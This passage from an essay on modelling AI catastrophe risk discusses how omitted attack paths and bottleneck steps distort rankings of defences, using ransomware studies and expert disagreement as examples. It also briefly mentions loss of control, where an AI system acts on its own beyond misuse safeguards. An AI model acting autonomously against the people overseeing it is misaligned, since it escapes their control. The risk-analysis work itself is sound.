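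Missing paths can reverse the ranking. Suppose the model leaves out another $300 million of harm, of which the first measure prevents none and the second prevents 20%. The first measure then prevents $40 million of harm in total, and the second prevents $80 million. This could happen with ransomware, because good backups let a company restore files that criminals have locked but do not stop them from publishing stolen ones. According to the cyberattack study by Murray and colleagues, the group Cl0p used to both lock and steal files but increasingly only steals them. A model built on its older attacks would overstate the value of backups.

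A ranking of protective measures against AI catastrophe would be even more vulnerable to this problem. Measures that work well against criminals who misuse AI may do little about a system that acts on its own, so a ranking from a model that covers only misuse is reliable only for misuse. Several models based on the same benchmarks and the same few experts could easily share a mistake, so their agreement would be little reassurance.

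Bottlenecks are the steps that most limit an attack. An attack whose three steps have probabilities of 90%, 80% and 10% has a 7.2% chance of success. If AI made the first two steps certain, that chance would rise only to 10%, but if AI instead raised the third step to 50%, it would rise to 36%. Developers should therefore test their systems carefully for abilities that would help with the third step.

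Halving any one of the three probabilities would halve the chance of success, so the third step isn't necessarily the best place for a defence. Defenders should look for the step that is cheapest to make harder, and check whether attackers have another way to complete it. Training staff to recognise fraudulent emails, for example, helps less if attackers can buy stolen passwords instead.

The cyberattack study gives mixed evidence about bottlenecks. Across its nine scenarios, AI seemed to help most with getting into a network, running malicious code and causing the final damage. But the pattern varied between scenarios, and in some the estimated chance of getting in fell. Murray and colleagues suspect that the simulated experts' narrow ranges partly caused this. These three steps are a reasonable guide to what human experts should examine next, but the evidence is not strong enough to decide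 which defences to buy.

The models have been most successful at locating disagreement. Their separate factors show that human and simulated experts differed tenfold in their estimates for ransomware mainly because they disagreed about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage they cause. The two groups largely agreed about an attack's chance of success, so more research into whether AI helps with each step of an attack would do little to bring their estimates closer.

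Security companies could help settle this disagreement because they already track ransomware groups. Murray and colleagues say one of their models predicts a substantial rise in ransomware attacks per group once AI can solve all of BountyBench's tasks, and that these companies should be able to notice it. If the rise didn't happen, the experts might have overestimated the uplift, or defences might have improved. Analysts could narrow down the explanation by checking whether the groups had used AI and whether their attempts had become more frequent but less successful. For loss of control, the main disagreement may concern a step like Carlsmith's fifth premise, for which there are no attempts to count.
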